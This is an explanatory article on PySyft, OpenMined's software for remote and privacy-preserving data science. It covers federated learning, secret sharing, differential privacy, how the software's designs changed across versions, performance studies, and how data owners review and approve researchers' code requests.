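# PySyft: from a privacy-preserving deep learning library to a remote data science platform

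## What PySyft is and the techniques it draws on

PySyft is open-source Python software, developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, for computing on data that stays with its owner. A data owner, such as a hospital, statistics office or company with sensitive records, sets up PySyft so that an outside researcher (a "data scientist" in PySyft's documents) can get an answer from the records without receiving them. OpenMined calls this remote data science. PySyft began in 2017 as a library for training neural networks on other people's data. OpenMined has since rebuilt it more than once, so the name PySyft refers to several quite different programs.

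### The data copy problem

People usually share a dataset for study by sending a copy. Once a copy exists, nobody can guarantee that it will be destroyed, even if every recipient means well. Hall, Jay and colleagues (2021) call this the data copy problem in *Syft 0.5*. Their example is DukeMTMC, a public dataset for research on tracking people across several cameras. It contained the faces of people who had not given permission for its later uses, and its publishers withdrew it after a controversy. Copies and derived datasets stayed online, and researchers kept publishing papers based on them.

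Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe the same problem as a loss of control over how information is used once it has been shared. A court may punish misuse later, but nothing technical prevents it. The shared copy also tends to contain far more information than the question requires. In one of their examples, a researcher wants a single number, the mean weight of newborns in a city, but would ordinarily have to obtain a record for every baby to calculate it.

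Trask and colleagues give two reasons why deleting names from data before sharing it doesn't fully protect privacy. Someone with enough other data can sometimes work out who the people in an "anonymised" database are. Some data also has no name column to delete. For example, it is hard to remove the personal information from an MRI scan without spoiling the scan for cancer research.

PySyft leaves the data where it is and sends the researcher's question to it. The data owner can hope to release only the answer. This is a more modest aim than solving the copy problem, which Trask and colleagues think nobody can ever truly solve, because the researcher can still copy the answer and pass it on.

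### OpenMined and the start of the project

Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher with a post at the University of Oxford, founded OpenMined and is an author of both papers above. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the PySyft repository to 18 July 2017. By late 2025, the index listed 539 people who had contributed code. PySyft's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the software.

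PySyft's stated purpose has changed over the years. OpenMined's *PyGrid*, an introduction to PySyft's early companion server software, presents PySyft as a library for "secure and private Deep Learning" that works inside PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main toolkits for building neural networks. By 2024 the emphasis had shifted, and OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* announces a version that goes beyond the earlier focus on federated learning to offer general tools for data privacy and governance. Three techniques recur throughout PySyft's history, though their importance to the design has varied a lot.

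### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across several data holders by moving the model, or changes to it, instead of the data. Suppose two hospitals want a shared model, and to keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model consists of one adjustable number, a weight, which starts at 2.0. A coordinating server sends this weight to both hospitals. Hospital A trains on its 100 patients and arrives at 2.4. Hospital B trains on its 300 patients and arrives at 2.8. Both send their new weights back, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of patients:

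(100 × 2.4 + 300 × 2.8) / 400 = 2.7

The server sends out 2.7 and the next round begins. A real network has millions of weights and needs many rounds, but training follows the same steps, and no patient record leaves either hospital.

The updates a hospital sends back can still reveal patient data. For example, a model might predict y from x with the formula wx + b, and a hospital might compute its update from a single patient, using squared error as the measure of the model's error. The hospital sends back two gradients, which are the slopes used to adjust w and b. The gradient for w is 2x(wx + b − y), and the gradient for b is 2(wx + b − y). Dividing the first by the second gives x, the patient's private value. With w = 1, b = 0, x = 3 and y = 5, the gradients are −12 and −4, and −12 / −4 = 3. The server knows w and b, so it can then recover y as well. Averaging over many patients obscures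 individual values but doesn't guarantee their privacy.

OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 2* distinguishes model-centric from data-centric federated learning. In the first, a server hosts the model, and phones or hospitals download it to train on their own data. In the second, the server hosts the data, and the researcher sends a model to it. PySyft's later designs developed from the data-centric approach.

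### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. One common building block is secret sharing, which OpenMined explains by splitting the number 5 into 2 and 3 and giving each piece to a different friend, so neither friend has the 5.

If all the pieces are positive, the friend with the 3 knows that the secret is bigger than 3. In a working scheme, the parties prevent this by counting modulo a fixed number, the way a clock counts hours. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 60 + 62 = 122 becomes 25.

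Now suppose that hospital A has 25 patients with a rare disease, hospital B has 7, and they want the total without telling each other their counts. Hospital A splits 25 into 60 and 62, keeps the 60 and sends the 62 to B. Hospital B splits 7 into 40 and 64 (104, which is 7 modulo 97), sends the 40 to A and keeps the 64. Each hospital adds the two shares in its possession:

- Hospital A: 60 + 40 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97
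- Hospital B: 62 + 64 = 126, which is 29 modulo 97

They then reveal these two sums and add them to get the total, 3 + 29 = 32. Hospital B saw the share 62 but learned nothing from it. A chose its own share at random from 0 to 96, and for every possible secret exactly one such share combines with 62 to give that secret, so all 97 secrets remain equally likely.

Multiplication is harder than addition. The product of 25 and 7 is 175, or 78 modulo 97. If each hospital multiplies its own two shares, A gets 72 and B gets 88, which add up to 63 instead of 78 because the full product also includes 62 × 40 and 60 × 64. Either hospital can work out 62 × 40, since both have seen both numbers, but only A knows the 60 and only B knows the 64. The hospitals must exchange more messages to compute 60 × 64, and a neural network multiplies constantly. Trask and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption,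 a way of calculating directly on encrypted numbers, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but much more traffic between the parties.

Private inputs can still leak in two ways. First, the parties can reconstruct every input if they pool their shares, so the method depends on at least one of them refusing to collude. Second, the result can reveal an input even when the protocol works correctly. If hospital A has 25 patients and sees a total of 32, it can subtract to learn that hospital B has 7. With ten hospitals in the sum, A would learn only the total for the other nine, but that added protection comes from the number of participants, not the cryptography.

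### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with the answer. It is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person, and data owners usually meet it by adding random noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith laid the groundwork in 2006. In the standard definition, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

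Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Any result would have been nearly as likely without your record in the data, so someone who sees the result can't tell much about whether your record was included or what it contained.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's presence in the dataset can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which offers little protection. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases in which this limit does not hold, and it must be very small. A procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so a delta of one in a thousand would permit this on a dataset of a thousand people.

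In the example of the 32 patients, adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospitals can add noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, so the published count is off by 2 on average and might be 30.6 or 35.1. Delta is zero here, and including or excluding any one patient changes the probability of any such result by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65.

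A researcher who asks the same question ten times and averages the answers can reduce the noise. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons, so ten questions at 0.5 each use a total of 5. Data owners therefore commonly treat epsilon as a budget, which they set in advance and each question draws down.

The noise in this example protects patients but not hospitals, because Hospital A can still subtract its 25 and conclude that B has about 7 cases. To hide B's count, the hospitals would have to scale the noise to the largest count a hospital could contribute, and with numbers this small, that much noise would obscure the answer.

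### Structured transparency

The framework connecting these techniques is structured transparency, a name that Trask and colleagues credit to Eric Drexler. A system has it to the extent that it enforces a preset standard for who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. The idea is much older than computers. A secret ballot gives the public a true count without revealing who voted for whom, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without anyone learning what is in it.

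Trask and colleagues divide the goal into five components and illustrate each using a mailed letter. The last column below lists the techniques they think help with each component.

| Component | What it guarantees | In the letter | Techniques that serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data cannot see it | The envelope | Federated learning, secure multi-party computation |
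| Output privacy | Those who receive the result cannot work back to the data | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The recipient can check that the data comes from a source they trust | The signature | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs, some forms of multi-party computation |
| Output verification | Someone can check how the data was processed | The wax seal | Verification tools combined with input privacy techniques |
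| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake can rely on the agreed use | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Secure multi-party computation |

The entry for federated learning is generous about its input privacy. The gradient example shows that a server can read a private value directly from an unprotected update, so strong input privacy requires additional protection, such as secret sharing of the updates.

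Multi-party computation appears under flow governance because it reveals nothing unless the holders of the shares take part. A hospital could give one share to a patients' association, which would give the association a veto that does not depend on anyone's good behaviour. The traditional solution is a trusted third party who sees everything, but this creates what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, because someone must then watch the third party and needs the same access to do it.

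Keeping data private makes it harder to verify. If hospital B enters 70 instead of 7, secret sharing hides the false number as well as it would the true one, and nobody notices. None of the three techniques, in its basic form, protects against this. A zero-knowledge proof can help by letting someone prove a specific statement about hidden data, such as that a trusted registry signed it, without revealing the rest.

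A system can satisfy all five components and still do harm. Trask and colleagues imagine someone who trains an algorithm on people's online activity with perfect encryption and differential privacy, then uses the insights to manipulate those same people. The framework covers how to enforce a flow of information, but not how to decide whether that flow is good.

Hall and colleagues built PySyft 0.5 to support the whole framework, and it relied heavily on cryptography. But the data owner could already approve or deny a researcher's requests by hand, or set a policy to do so automatically. Human approval later became central to the design. OpenMined now describes the simplest arrangement as one where the data owner's staff review the researcher's code and run it, and says the privacy techniques reduce the waiting and reviewing. Under this arrangement, output privacy depends on how much the reviewer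 notices, unless the data owner also adds differential privacy.

### The designs in order

PySyft's version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. OpenMined's *Releases* describes 0.3.0, from 2020, as a "complete rewrite" of the 0.2 line, and the first release candidate of 0.5 came out on 1 April 2021. For 0.8.6, OpenMined's *Perform data science on data* has tutorials on submitting, reviewing and approving code. The file-based design started in a separate repository, syft-client, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 20 August 2025. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists a syft-client release as recent as 2 April 2026, and the same code now fills OpenMined's main repository under the heading *PySyft v2*.

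| Dates | Versions | Design |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 to 2020 | Up to 0.2.9 | Tensor chains: layers around arrays of numbers add remote control or encryption |
| 2020 to the turn of 2022–23 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Remote objects and servers: the researcher works through pointers, local objects that stand for data on the owner's machine |
| 2023 to early 2025 | 0.8 and 0.9 | Code requests: the researcher submits code, and the data owner approves or refuses it |
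| August 2025 to 2026 | syft-client, then PySyft v2 | File-based exchange: code and results travel as files through cloud storage such as Google Drive |

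## The library years: tensors, pointers and encrypted computation

PySyft's first design let a researcher write almost ordinary PyTorch code for data on somebody else's machine. PyTorch keeps data and model weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and PySyft changed what happened when code used a tensor. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) describes the mechanism and its first tests. OpenMined has since replaced this design and its successors up to version 0.7.

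### Chains and pointers

Every PyTorch tensor headed a chain of objects called SyftTensors. Each SyftTensor represented a state of the data or a change to it, and commands passed down the chain. For data on the researcher's own machine, the chain also included a LocalTensor, which ran the normal PyTorch operation.

Suppose a researcher had a tensor `x` and a connection to a hospital's computer, which PySyft called a worker. Calling `x.send(hospital)` moved `x` and any tensors chained to it to the hospital, leaving behind an empty tensor with a pointer attached. The pointer recorded who held the data and where. If the researcher then ran `x + x`, PySyft sent the command to the hospital's computer, which did the addition, kept the answer and returned another pointer. Calling `get()` on that pointer retrieved the answer.

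In the 2018 design, a pointer by itself protected very little, so any real protection had to come from encryption or noise. Ryffel and colleagues describe `get()` as just as simple to call as `send()`, and they mention no step at which the data owner could refuse. Later 0.2 releases had a PrivateTensor with a list of allowed users, according to OpenMined's release notes.

### Encrypted arithmetic

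PySyft encrypted tensors with SPDZ, a secret-sharing protocol. An encrypted tensor was a list of pointers, each to a share on a different worker. SPDZ works only on integers, so PySyft added a link to the chain that encoded decimals as integers. With three decimal places, 2.5 became 2500 and 1.2 became 1200. Their product was 3,000,000, which PySyft had to divide by 1000 to restore the original scale, giving 3000, the encoding of 3.0.

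To multiply shared numbers, such as two hospitals' secret counts of 25 and 7, SPDZ uses random numbers prepared in advance. Somebody picks a and b at random, calculates c = ab, and gives each hospital one share of all three. Say a = 10, b = 3 and c = 30. The hospitals jointly reveal only the differences d = 25 − 10 = 15 and e = 7 − 3 = 4, and then use

25 × 7 = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 30 + 45 + 40 + 60 = 175

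Each hospital can compute its share of this sum alone, because d and e are public and the other terms are shares multiplied by public numbers. One hospital also adds d·e. The differences d and e reveal nothing about 25 or 7 to anyone who doesn't know a and b.

Whoever prepared the triple knows its values and could recover both counts after seeing d and e. PySyft had a trusted third party prepare the triples. In SyMPC, the encryption library that OpenMined wrote for version 0.5, Hall and colleagues presume that this third party is the machine orchestrating the computation, which is an awkward choice if that machine can also see d and e.

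To run neural networks on encrypted data, PySyft also replaced max pooling, which picks the largest of several numbers, with averaging, and the usual ReLU activation with an approximate sigmoid curve. Max pooling and ReLU both require comparisons, which take a lot of computation when the numbers are encrypted.

In the 2018 version, a dishonest worker could alter its share and corrupt the model undetected. Ryffel and colleagues suggested adding authentication codes to the shares, as SPDZ's designers had proposed. Without these codes, the encryption was suitable only for "honest-but-curious" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

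### Noise, accuracy and speed in 2018

The 2018 paper also trained models with differential privacy. At each step, PySyft chose a worker at random and sampled some of its records. The worker calculated the gradients, clipped them to limit their size and added Gaussian noise before sending them to the model's owner, because an unprotected gradient can reveal a patient's exact value. PySyft tracked the total privacy loss, measured as epsilon, with a "privacy accountant" from earlier research by Martín Abadi and colleagues.

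Ryffel and colleagues tried this on two small datasets. The model predicts house prices on Boston Housing, and which of 768 patients have diabetes on Pima Indian Diabetes. Delta was 0.00001 in every private run.

| Epsilon | Boston Housing, mean squared error | Pima diabetes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
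| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |

On the housing data, turning on differential privacy caused nearly all of the loss in performance, and loosening the privacy budget hardly helped. The diabetes results are worse than they look, because at epsilon 1 and below the private model did no better than always answering "no diabetes". That would score about 65%, the share of patients in the dataset without diabetes. Datasets this small are a hard test for differential privacy because each person has a larger effect on the result.

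PySyft was also slow. Ten epochs (passes through the data) on Boston Housing took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch. With virtual workers, which imitate separate machines inside one computer, they took 10.1 seconds, 46 times as long, even without a network. They took 14.6 seconds with workers communicating over sockets and 15.3 seconds with virtual workers and differential privacy. Ryffel and colleagues gave no time for encrypted training, which would probably have been the slowest. They said they hadn't yet worked on efficiency.

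### Later tests of the early library

In *A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (2020), Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach timed encrypted predictions. Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach had also co-written the 2018 paper, so the test wasn't fully independent, though its results weren't favorable to PySyft. The largest of the three networks predicted from a cell image whether the patient had malaria.

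| Software | Protection | Seconds per image | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | None | 0.0011 | None |
| PySyft | Secure multi-party computation | 8.26 | 38.56 MB |
| CrypTen | Secure multi-party computation | 0.25 | 8.29 MB |
| TF-Trusted | Isolated area of an Intel chip | 0.14 | Not reported |
| HE-Transformer | Homomorphic encryption | 548.94 | 56,703.68 MB |

Encryption did not reduce accuracy. PySyft scored 94.85%, the same as the unencrypted PyTorch model, but it took 33 times as long as CrypTen, a Facebook library that uses the same family of techniques. Haralampieva and colleagues attributed the delay to the way PySyft packed and sent its messages. The workers were virtual and ran on one machine, so a real network would have added more delay. OpenMined responded to the speed problem. According to its release notes, version 0.2.8 added CrypTen as a backend, and 0.2.9 sped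 up an existing method, function secret sharing, to five times the speed of SecureNN, another of PySyft's protocols.

*An Experiment Study on Federated Learning Testbed* (Shen and Xue, 2021), which was independent of the project, timed a PySyft tutorial that trains a network to guess a person's native language from their surname. The 20,074 surnames were split between two workers. Training took 7 minutes 19 seconds with virtual workers and 101 minutes 23 seconds over WebSockets, even though all the traffic stayed on one computer. PySyft sent a separate instruction for every step of training, and the workers returned the model after every surname. At about 330 KB per transfer and 10,000 surnames per worker, each worker exchanged 3.3 GB in each direction to train on a 10.28 MB dataset.

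Much of this came from the tutorial's settings. Returning the model after every 100 surnames would have cut the model traffic to about 33 MB, though it might have reduced accuracy. PySyft could also already group instructions together.

PySyft sent the models unencrypted, and Shen and Xue showed that anyone intercepting the traffic could rebuild them using PySyft's own receiving code. An eavesdropper could compare the model before and after it trained on each surname and so obtain an update calculated from one person's record, which is about the worst case for leakage in federated learning.

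Sources disagree on whether a PySyft user in 2020 could have added differential privacy. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) lists it among PySyft's features, and Shen and Xue wrote that PySyft supported it for local data. But in *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich and colleagues examined the software as of the end of May 2020 and found no differential privacy mechanism, although OpenMined's website advertised many. They also found a warning in PySyft's documentation: "Do NOT use this code to protect data (private or otherwise)".

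Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues were introducing a competing product, Sherpa.ai, and seem to have overstated at least part of their case. They reported that PySyft had no way to aggregate models, yet OpenMined's notes for the 0.2 series mention a federated averaging function. The notes also mention code for PATE, a differential privacy method in which "teacher" models vote, with added noise, on how to train a "student". But this doesn't show that users could install the clipping-and-noise training from the 2018 paper, which was most likely an experiment that never became a supported feature. The 2019 survey criticized PySyft for having tutorials but no detailed account of its interfaces or architecture, which may be why people who looked closely reached different conclusions.

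### The rewrite and Duet

OpenMined rebuilt PySyft for version 0.3.0 in 2020 and pointed new users to Duet, a tool that connects one data owner with one researcher. The new version replaced the tensor chain with an allowlist of the Python functions that a researcher could call remotely and the type of result each one returned. When the researcher called a function on a pointer, PySyft immediately created a new pointer of the right type and sent a signed message to the owner's machine. That machine looked up the real function, ran it and put the result in a store under the owner's control. It rejected calls to any function that wasn't on the allowlist.

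OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid* shows a session from start to finish:

1. The data owner opens a Python notebook, starts Duet and gives the researcher a session ID. The researcher joins and sends back an ID of their own.
2. The owner labels some data and makes it searchable. The researcher sees the labels and gets pointers to the data.
3. The researcher calculates a sum through a pointer. The answer stays on the owner's machine.
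4. The researcher requests the answer, giving the request a name ("sum") and a reason ("To see the result").
5. The owner accepts, and the number appears in the researcher's notebook.

The allowlist stopped a researcher from running arbitrary code, but it couldn't protect privacy alone, since an ordinary function can pick out one patient's row. Privacy depended on the owner deciding whether to release each result. The calculation had already run by then, and the request list in OpenMined's example shows only a name, a reason and an ID. An owner who wanted to know how the researcher had computed "sum" would have to investigate separately.

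Owners could also automate their decisions. In OpenMined's *Duet Demo*, the owner sets one rule that accepts requests named "cuda_is_available", used to check whether the machine has a suitable graphics processor, and another that refuses requests named "loss". The researcher can then train a model without seeing how well training is going. But the rules match requests by name, and the researcher chooses the name. As the demo presents them, nothing would stop a researcher from requesting raw records under the name "cuda_is_available". OpenMined advised that the two sides needed "open and honest communication", which is reasonable for colleagues but a weak safeguard against a stranger.

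Duet's connections were more secure than those Shen and Xue had intercepted. A server run by OpenMined put the two machines in contact, and they then connected directly over WebRTC, which is common in video calls and encrypts its data channel. Error messages were generic by default so that a failed command wouldn't leak data.

### Splitting a network between two parties

Hall and colleagues used Duet to test a case in which both sides had something to keep private. The data owner had an image of a handwritten digit and wanted a prediction. The researcher had a trained network and didn't want to give it away. Hall and colleagues split the network in two, because running all of it on the image under homomorphic encryption would be slow. The owner ran the early layers on the unencrypted image, then encrypted the output and sent it to the researcher. The researcher ran the remaining layers on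 the encrypted output and returned a result that only the owner could decrypt.

With the two convolutional layers on the owner's side, the researcher's encrypted step took 4.17 seconds. Hall and colleagues then moved one more layer and the squaring operation after it to the owner's side. This cut the encrypted step to 97 milliseconds and shrank the encrypted message from 270 KB to 140 KB. Fewer multiplications in a row let them use smaller encryption parameters, which made every remaining operation faster.

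Hall and colleagues warn that sharing too many of a model's layers exposes it to theft, and the faster version probably shares too many. It hides only the last layer, which is a linear formula. The data owner knows that layer's inputs and outputs, so after enough predictions they could solve for its weights with ordinary algebra.

PySyft 0.5 relied on outside libraries for differential privacy. Hall and colleagues trained the network with Opacus, a library from Facebook, to protect the people in the training data.

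### Servers and automatic privacy budgets

Duet worked best when both people were at their notebooks. Versions 0.6 and 0.7 moved the work to PyGrid, OpenMined's server software. A data owner set up a domain server (later renamed a datasite) that held the data and received researchers' requests at any hour. A separate network server let researchers search for datasets across many domains. OpenMined's *General terms*, a glossary for this system, lists a compliance officer role for staff who accept or deny requests on the owner's behalf.

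The larger ambition was to make most of those decisions unnecessary. In *Towards General-purpose Infrastructure for Protecting Scientific Data Under Study*, Trask and Prakash (2021) argued for a system that would prevent leaks automatically, so that people could study data "without data owners actively participating in experiments". According to OpenMined's glossary, the data owner would set a privacy budget in advance, and the software could enforce it.

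PySyft kept a separate privacy budget, or epsilon, for each pairing of a researcher with a person in the data. OpenMined's example has 500 patients and 10 researchers, so it has 5000 epsilons. This is much finer than a single budget for the whole dataset, and one researcher's questions don't use up another's budget. But it assumes that researchers don't cooperate. Epsilons add up, so if ten researchers each used an epsilon of 1 on the same patient and pooled their answers, their combined epsilon could be 10.

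The right amount of noise depends on how far one person could change a result, so PySyft stored the minimum and maximum possible values alongside the data. For example, if ages run from 0 to 120, adding or removing one person can change a sum of ages by at most 120. Version 0.7 replaced number-by-number tracking with tensors that, according to OpenMined's release notes, worked at the scale of a billion rows. The notes credit a collaboration with Twitter but include no speeds or error rates.

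Twitter wanted outside researchers to check its algorithms without receiving its users' data. In a submission to the White House, OpenMined (2022) called the project experimental. It described a dataset of one billion tweets, a synthetic version for researchers to work on, and a privacy budget for each Twitter user. In Twitter's *investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, the first milestone was to use synthetic data to repeat the company's study of how it amplified political content, with the real data to be used later.

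Combining the privacy engine with encryption was much further from practical use. The 0.7 release notes list an "initial" version of training with both differential privacy and secure multi-party computation, for an XOR example. XOR takes two yes-or-no inputs and returns yes when they differ, so the complete dataset has four rows. Training on it is a sensible first check that the code runs, but provides almost no evidence about whether the combination could train a useful model.

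In September 2022, *Bridging communities* (Ostrowski, Ingerman and Vala, 2022) announced a link between PySyft and TensorFlow Federated, Google's federated learning software. A researcher logged in to a domain server and sent it a model and training settings. The server treated each user's records as if they were on a separate device. It trained on a few users at a time, clipped their updates, added noise and averaged the results. This way, federated learning could limit what the model revealed about any one user, even though all the data was in one place.

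It was a proof of concept and lacked the policy engine that would have let the owner restrict the researcher's settings. In the published example, the researcher sets the noise multiplier to 0.05. This normally makes the noise only 5% as large as the biggest change one user's update can make, which is far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

OpenMined also warned that version 0.7 was "not yet ready for pilots on private data without our assistance". It had already introduced Duet as infrastructure for remote data science, and data owners using Duet were already accepting and refusing requests. In version 0.8, owners approved the code itself instead of a finished result. The automatic privacy engine was later removed. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* describes a later PySyft with no built-in differential privacy, where researchers and data owners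 choose a library and track the privacy budget themselves.

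## The redesign: sending code for the data owner's approval

From version 0.8 on, the researcher writes a whole Python function and submits it as a code request, and the data owner can read it before it runs on any private data.

### What OpenMined rebuilt, and what it dropped

In its release notes for 0.8.0, OpenMined says it rebuilt the server "from ground up". A data owner could now start a server inside a Python session for testing, then move to containers for real use. The release also let researchers submit their own functions. Each function comes with an input policy, which fixes the data it can run on, and an output policy, which can limit how often it runs and what it returns. A new object type pairs the private data with mock data, so the same code works on either.

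The notes give fairly thin reasons for the redesign, listing "custom code deployment", speed and a better experience for developers. They also include thanks to the Christchurch Call, a government-led initiative against extremist content online, whose work on recommendation algorithms helped drive the release. OpenMined's product page, *PySyft*, has a fuller argument. Researchers look at private data partly because they need something to write their code against, and partly because they learn by running calculations and seeing the results. Mock data meets the first need, and submitting code for review meets the second, at least if the reviews come back quickly enough.

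Unlike Duet's request list, a code request shows the owner the entire calculation. Organisations may also find code review easier to accept than automatic privacy software. *OpenMined*, a page about PySyft on the UK government's website, says manual methods let organisations new to privacy technology get comfortable with it, while automated methods scale better.

The 0.8.0 release notes do not announce the removal of 0.7's automatic privacy engine. They list a registry of the people in the data, which such an engine would need, but no feature that adds noise or tracks a privacy budget. In the same notes, OpenMined urged everyone to stop using 0.7, but as of 0.8.2 it was still telling students on its remote data science course to use that version.

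OpenMined's later *Syft Code Policies* documentation says explicitly that PySyft does not offer release under a privacy budget by default, and invites outside developers to contribute it. OpenMined's January 2025 tutorial on differential privacy uses a separate library, OpenDP. The UK government page mentions "automated means of differential privacy" in software built for online platforms, so OpenMined may have kept some automation for particular partners, but the standard 0.9 release did not include it.

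### One request from start to finish

OpenMined announced PySyft 0.9 with an example that uses a breast cancer dataset from scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. The dataset has 30 measurements for each of 569 tumour samples. The data owner starts a Datasite, logs in and uploads two versions of the table. One has the real measurements, and the other is mock data, which in this example is a same-sized table of random numbers between 0 and 1.

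These random numbers are safe to share because they contain nothing from the real table except its dimensions. The researcher can use them to check that the code runs, but not whether the analysis is any good. They aren't on the same scale as the real cell areas, which run into the hundreds, and a model trained on them can't show whether the real measurements predict anything.

The owner then creates an account for the researcher, "Dr. Anthony E. Stark" of the Stark Research Institute. The announcement ends there. OpenMined's tutorial continues with the same cancer data, but its characters are Owen, who manages a laboratory, and Rachel, an outside researcher.

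In OpenMined's *Part 3*, Rachel logs in and finds two tables, one of measurements and one of diagnoses. She can open the mock version of each, but PySyft blocks her from opening the real ones. She writes a function that splits the patients into training and test groups, rescales the measurements and trains a logistic regression, a simple model for sorting cases into classes. The function returns only the model's accuracy on each group.

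Rachel tests the function on the mock data, then marks it as single-use, which limits it to one run on those two tables. She submits it with a description of her study. Its status is now "pending", and when she tries to run it anyway, she gets an error.

In OpenMined's *Part 4*, Owen reads the description and the code, then runs the function on the mock data. He gets the same numbers as Rachel because she fixed the random seed that decides how the patients are split. He then runs the function on the real data, sees the result and approves the request.

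In OpenMined's *Part 5*, Rachel calls her function again and this time receives the real accuracies, 0.986 on the training group and 0.972 on the test group. Given the size of the dataset, these work out to 420 correct out of 426 and 139 out of 143.

The tutorial accidentally shows how a reviewer can miss something. Rachel's description says she will process the diagnoses with a tool called LabelEncoder, but her code doesn't use it. Owen still finds that the code meets expectations. This mismatch is harmless, but comparing the description with the code is a large part of Owen's job.

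PySyft also lets an owner approve a request without running the code first. OpenMined does this in its guide to policies, with a function that returns the private data unchanged.

### Putting the private data behind an air gap

Rachel and Owen use the same server, which holds both the mock and the private data. OpenMined's *Datasite Server* acknowledges that this exposes the private data to attacks over the network, including attacks by someone impersonating the researcher. For more sensitive data, it recommends two servers with no connection between them.

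The "low-side" server holds only mock data and can be open to the public. Researchers write, test and submit their code there. An employee of the data owner then transfers the request to the "high-side" server, which holds the private data. Staff review the code, run it and carry the approved result back. OpenMined borrowed this design from the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for computers that hold classified information. Under those rules, material can move up to the more secret system with few checks but must pass much stricter ones to come down.

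An air gap is good protection against hackers. It also limits malicious code, because a program on the high side can't send data over the internet to its author. But the result still has to cross the gap, and it can carry private data. For example, a dishonest researcher could write a function that hides a patient's age in the last few decimal places of an accuracy score. The owner still has to notice when a result breaks the rules, so OpenMined understates the risks of the air-gapped arrangement. It lists them as "None", on the grounds that owners can enforce their existing rules.

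### Two harmless requests that reveal a salary

Suppose a company has 100 employees and lets researchers study their pay. A researcher requests the mean salary, and the company approves. The answer is 50,000. A second request asks for the mean among employees who meet some condition, which happens to exclude exactly one person. The answer is 49,900. The researcher can now calculate:

- Total for 100 people: 100 × 50,000 = 5,000,000
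- Total for 99 people: 99 × 49,900 = 4,940,100
- Salary of the missing person: 5,000,000 − 4,940,100 = 59,900

Both requests return a single average over about 100 people, and either would be fine alone. Statisticians call comparing the two averages to work out one person's data a differencing attack. A researcher might do this unintentionally, and two researchers could do it together by sharing their results.

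OpenMined's first defence is to have people read the code. It says that in the highest security setting, no research code runs on private data without employees "observing every line". A reviewer would be suspicious of a line that excludes employee number 47, but nobody can tell from the code alone if a condition like "joined after 2015 or works outside the legal department" excludes just one person. To find out, the owner would have to run the condition on the real data, count the people included and compare the group with those in every earlier release.

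The built-in policies don't prevent this attack. `ExactMatch` restricts approved code to the data named in the request, and `OutputPolicyExecuteOnce` restricts it to one run. The salary requests comply with both. Owners can write their own policies, but one that releases only aggregates would still allow both answers, since both are aggregates. A policy can also keep a record between runs, but OpenMined describes this as a record for repeated runs of the same code. The attack uses two different functions, so the owner would need to build a way to track releases across all requests.

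OpenMined's example of a custom policy allows a function to run up to ten times. The demonstration isn't very reassuring, because in the published output the researcher runs the approved function and gets a permission error, followed by a result from the mock data.

Differential privacy addresses the problem. OpenMined's tutorial on it starts from a similar question, whether removing one person from a list of ages would change the average. Suppose the company caps salaries at 200,000 for the calculation and the headcounts are already public. One person can then change the total by at most 200,000. With an epsilon of 1 for each request, the company adds Laplace noise with a scale of 200,000 to each total before dividing. Each published mean is off by about 2,000 on average, or 4%, which is tolerable for many purposes. But a researcher who subtracts one total from the other gets an estimate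 of the missing salary that is off by 300,000 on average, too much to be useful.

The two answers together use an epsilon of 2, which the company would have to track itself in PySyft 0.9.

### The cost of reviewing everything

OpenMined admits that manual review makes researchers wait and creates work for data owners. It gives no figures for either, which is a significant gap because whether the system is practical probably depends on how long these take. Research is iterative, so one study may need several reviews. If Rachel wants to try a second model, drop an odd measurement and then rerun everything on younger patients, she could have to submit three more requests.

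The reviewer also needs an unusual combination of skills. Owners who follow the tutorial assess both privacy and security, so the reviewer has to understand the statistics, spot ways a result could leak data and recognise malicious Python. A hospital that employs someone with these skills probably needs them for other work too.

In the README for 0.8.6, OpenMined promised "No more weeks of wait times" for results, which manual review can't guarantee. OpenMined's solution is to approve some requests automatically, using access controls, limits on the number of queries or differential privacy, but its Datasite documentation describes this as an area of "active development".

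### An outside assessment

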